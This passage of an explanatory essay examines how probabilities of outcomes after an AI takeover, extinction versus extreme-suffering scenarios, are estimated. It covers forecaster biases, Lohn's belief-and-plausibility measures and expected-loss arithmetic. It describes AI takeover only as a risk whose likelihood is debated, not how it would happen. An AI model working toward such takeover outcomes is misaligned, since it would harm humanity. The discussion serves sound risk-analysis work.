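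Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards. About 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that discussed AI. They note that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty fairly well, but few people who had published such estimates reported having any. They also warn that overconfidence and confirmation bias are especially troublesome when people's names are attached to their estimates.

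More data wouldn't necessarily produce agreement. Beard and colleagues describe two papers that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from influenza research. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though researchers have records of laboratory accidents to work from, which they don't have for AI takeovers.

### Shared numbers

Averaging many guesses helps most when people make their mistakes independently. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably talked or seen one another's figures. The 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. That list may have partly influenced the experts' eventual forecast of 3%.

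In the 2023 follow-up, participants relied strongly on people they already agreed with. For each group, the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say that their estimate of AI catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own forecast to 6%. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

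The suffering estimates come from an even smaller group of people. Gloor co-wrote two of the main papers on how likely s-risks are, and DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé have written together. Agreement among several of them that an outcome is plausible is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never read one another's work.

### Very small probabilities

People are particularly bad at putting numbers on rare events. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one form of the question. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, with another form that asked for odds and gave examples of unlikely events.

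Experienced forecasters also had trouble settling on a number. In the 2023 study, one sceptic entered a chance of one in ten million and later said they had meant to type one in a million. Another kept changing the number of zeros, the last time "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A third worked through a chain of conditional probabilities and got about one hundredth of their direct estimate. That gap is roughly as large as the one Christiano thought there was between the probabilities of s-risks and existential risks.

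This makes the more precise-looking suffering estimates hard to trust. Kokotajlo estimated 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten, and Drescher called one of her figures a wild guess. Both caveats were sensible, but even a factor of ten may be too narrow. Christiano said of a different set of estimates in Aird's database, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers," and his comment applies widely.

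### Looking for the worst

Gloor has warned that searching for the worst scenarios invites confirmation bias and the winner's curse. Someone who spends years imagining how the future could become hellish will find many ways, and may look less carefully for reasons why each would fail. The winner's curse is a statistical problem. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the scenarios researchers judge most dangerous will tend to be those whose danger they overestimated.

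Suppose ten scenarios each have a true probability of 0.1%, and a researcher's estimate of each is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. The chance that the researcher will estimate at least one scenario's probability at 1% is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98%. The researcher may then write a paper about that scenario.

Other biases could make the estimates too low. Severe suffering is unpleasant to think about, and few people study it. People may also underestimate the combined chance of many routes to suffering, as Althaus and Gloor argued. It isn't clear which errors are larger, so dividing every published figure by ten to correct for the winner's curse would also be a guess.

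Estimates are harder to compare because their definitions differ. Aird writes that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone was estimating, and he dealt mostly with extinction and existential catastrophe, which are simpler to define than an s-risk.

### Why estimate at all?

Beard and colleagues still think people should quantify these risks. Money and researchers are limited, and some measures reduce one danger while increasing another, so anyone choosing between them is already judging probabilities. Avoiding numbers makes that judgement harder to see. 80,000 Hours calls the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction "very low", and Althaus and Gloor call suffering outcomes "significant", but the probabilities they have in mind could be similar or differ by a factor of a thousand.

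Estimates are also more useful when they are published with the steps behind them. Greenblatt's readers could replace his 85% with 15% and see what changed, which isn't possible with a 1% given on its own.

Beard and colleagues favour structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see anonymous summaries of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. No large study appears to have used such a method to estimate the probability of suffering after an AI takeover. Doing so wouldn't make the forecasts easier to check against reality, but it could ensure that everyone estimates the same event under the same condition.

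### Belief and plausibility

One number also can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes using other measures alongside probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides: one has a star and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

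- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, since one side definitely has one.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after removing the evidence against a star, is 4/6, since only two sides are definitely blank.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if the unseen sides resemble the ones already seen.

The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance, and it disappears once someone has seen every side. For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N) and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N).

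Lohn applies this to the two groups in the 2023 study, whose initial probabilities were about 0.001 and 0.25. Both groups could have assigned 0.0005 to belief in a catastrophe, with the sceptics assigning 0.4995 to disbelief and 0.5 to what they didn't know, and the concerned group assigning 0.0015 and 0.998. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe was and how much they didn't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but the participants' comments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

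The method could help explain some of the disagreement about suffering. Here are invented values for two outcomes, given takeover:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Torment-level outcome | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.901 | 1% |

In this example, torment is 1/25 as probable as extinction, and the evidence for it is 1/100 as strong. But torment is more plausible than extinction, because there is less evidence against it. Someone could therefore consistently hold that s-risks are highly plausible but much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni holds a similar position, although he doesn't use these measures.

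High plausibility may just mean that nobody has studied a question, so even a bizarre new scenario could score close to one on this measure. The torment figure of 0.901 is therefore a good reason for more research, but it is weak evidence that torment will happen.

Combining experts' answers is also difficult because the result depends on what the rest of each answer represents. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it falls to 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 under one standard rule, or 0.042 under another. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. His simplest recommendation, which avoids most of these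 problems, is to ask people separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it.

### When one in a hundred is enough

A low ratio to extinction doesn't settle which outcome deserves more attention, because a torment-level outcome is worse. Suppose that extinction has a 25% chance given takeover and torment has a 0.25% chance, a ratio of 1 to 100. Measure each loss against a good future, and let extinction cost one unit. If torment would be 200 times as bad, the expected losses are:

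- extinction: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- torment: 0.0025 × 200 = 0.50

Torment accounts for twice as much expected loss as extinction if it is 200 times as bad, the same amount if it is 100 times as bad, and half as much if it is 50 times as bad.

Uncertainty about the ratio somewhat strengthens the case for taking torment seriously. If the ratio is equally likely to be 1/1,000, 1/100 or 1/10, the average is 0.037, or about 1/27. The expected losses would then be equal if torment were 27 times as bad as extinction. Most of that average comes from the 1/10 value, so evidence against it would matter much more than evidence against 1/1,000.

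The severity figure depends on ethical views. For someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because about eight billion people would die, a future with 10^25 suffering minds could easily be more than 100 times worse. Someone who also counts the loss of 10^35 happy future lives may think extinction is the larger loss. The comparison also doesn't settle which risk to spend money on, since one might be much easier to reduce.

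The usual objection is that this reasoning lets tiny, invented probabilities dominate every decision. Perry's stranger, who threatens to simulate 10^40 suffering minds, is an example of Pascal's mugging. Even if the chance that the stranger was telling the truth were only one in 10^30, the expected number of suffering minds would be 10^10, more than the number of people now alive. If the victim gave the threat a lower probability, the stranger could threaten to simulate more minds.

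A ratio of 1 to 100 is not in itself a case of Pascal's mugging. People insure against much less likely events, and a probability of 0.25% is far too high to ignore if the estimate is sound. The Pascal's mugging objection is stronger when the probability is something like 10^-20 and is treated as above zero only because nobody can prove it is zero. The opposite possibility is then usually just as easy to imagine. Tomasik's calculation about giving an AI a concern for suffering had this problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of reversing that concern was enough to make the attempt harmful on average.

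Most published estimates of suffering fall between these cases. Drescher's lowest figure is 1 in 1,000 and Kokotajlo's central figure is 1 in 30,000. Insurers routinely work with probabilities this small, but they have claims records, while each of these figures comes from one person's judgement. The objection is therefore less that the figures are small than that someone could easily have given a number 100 times smaller.
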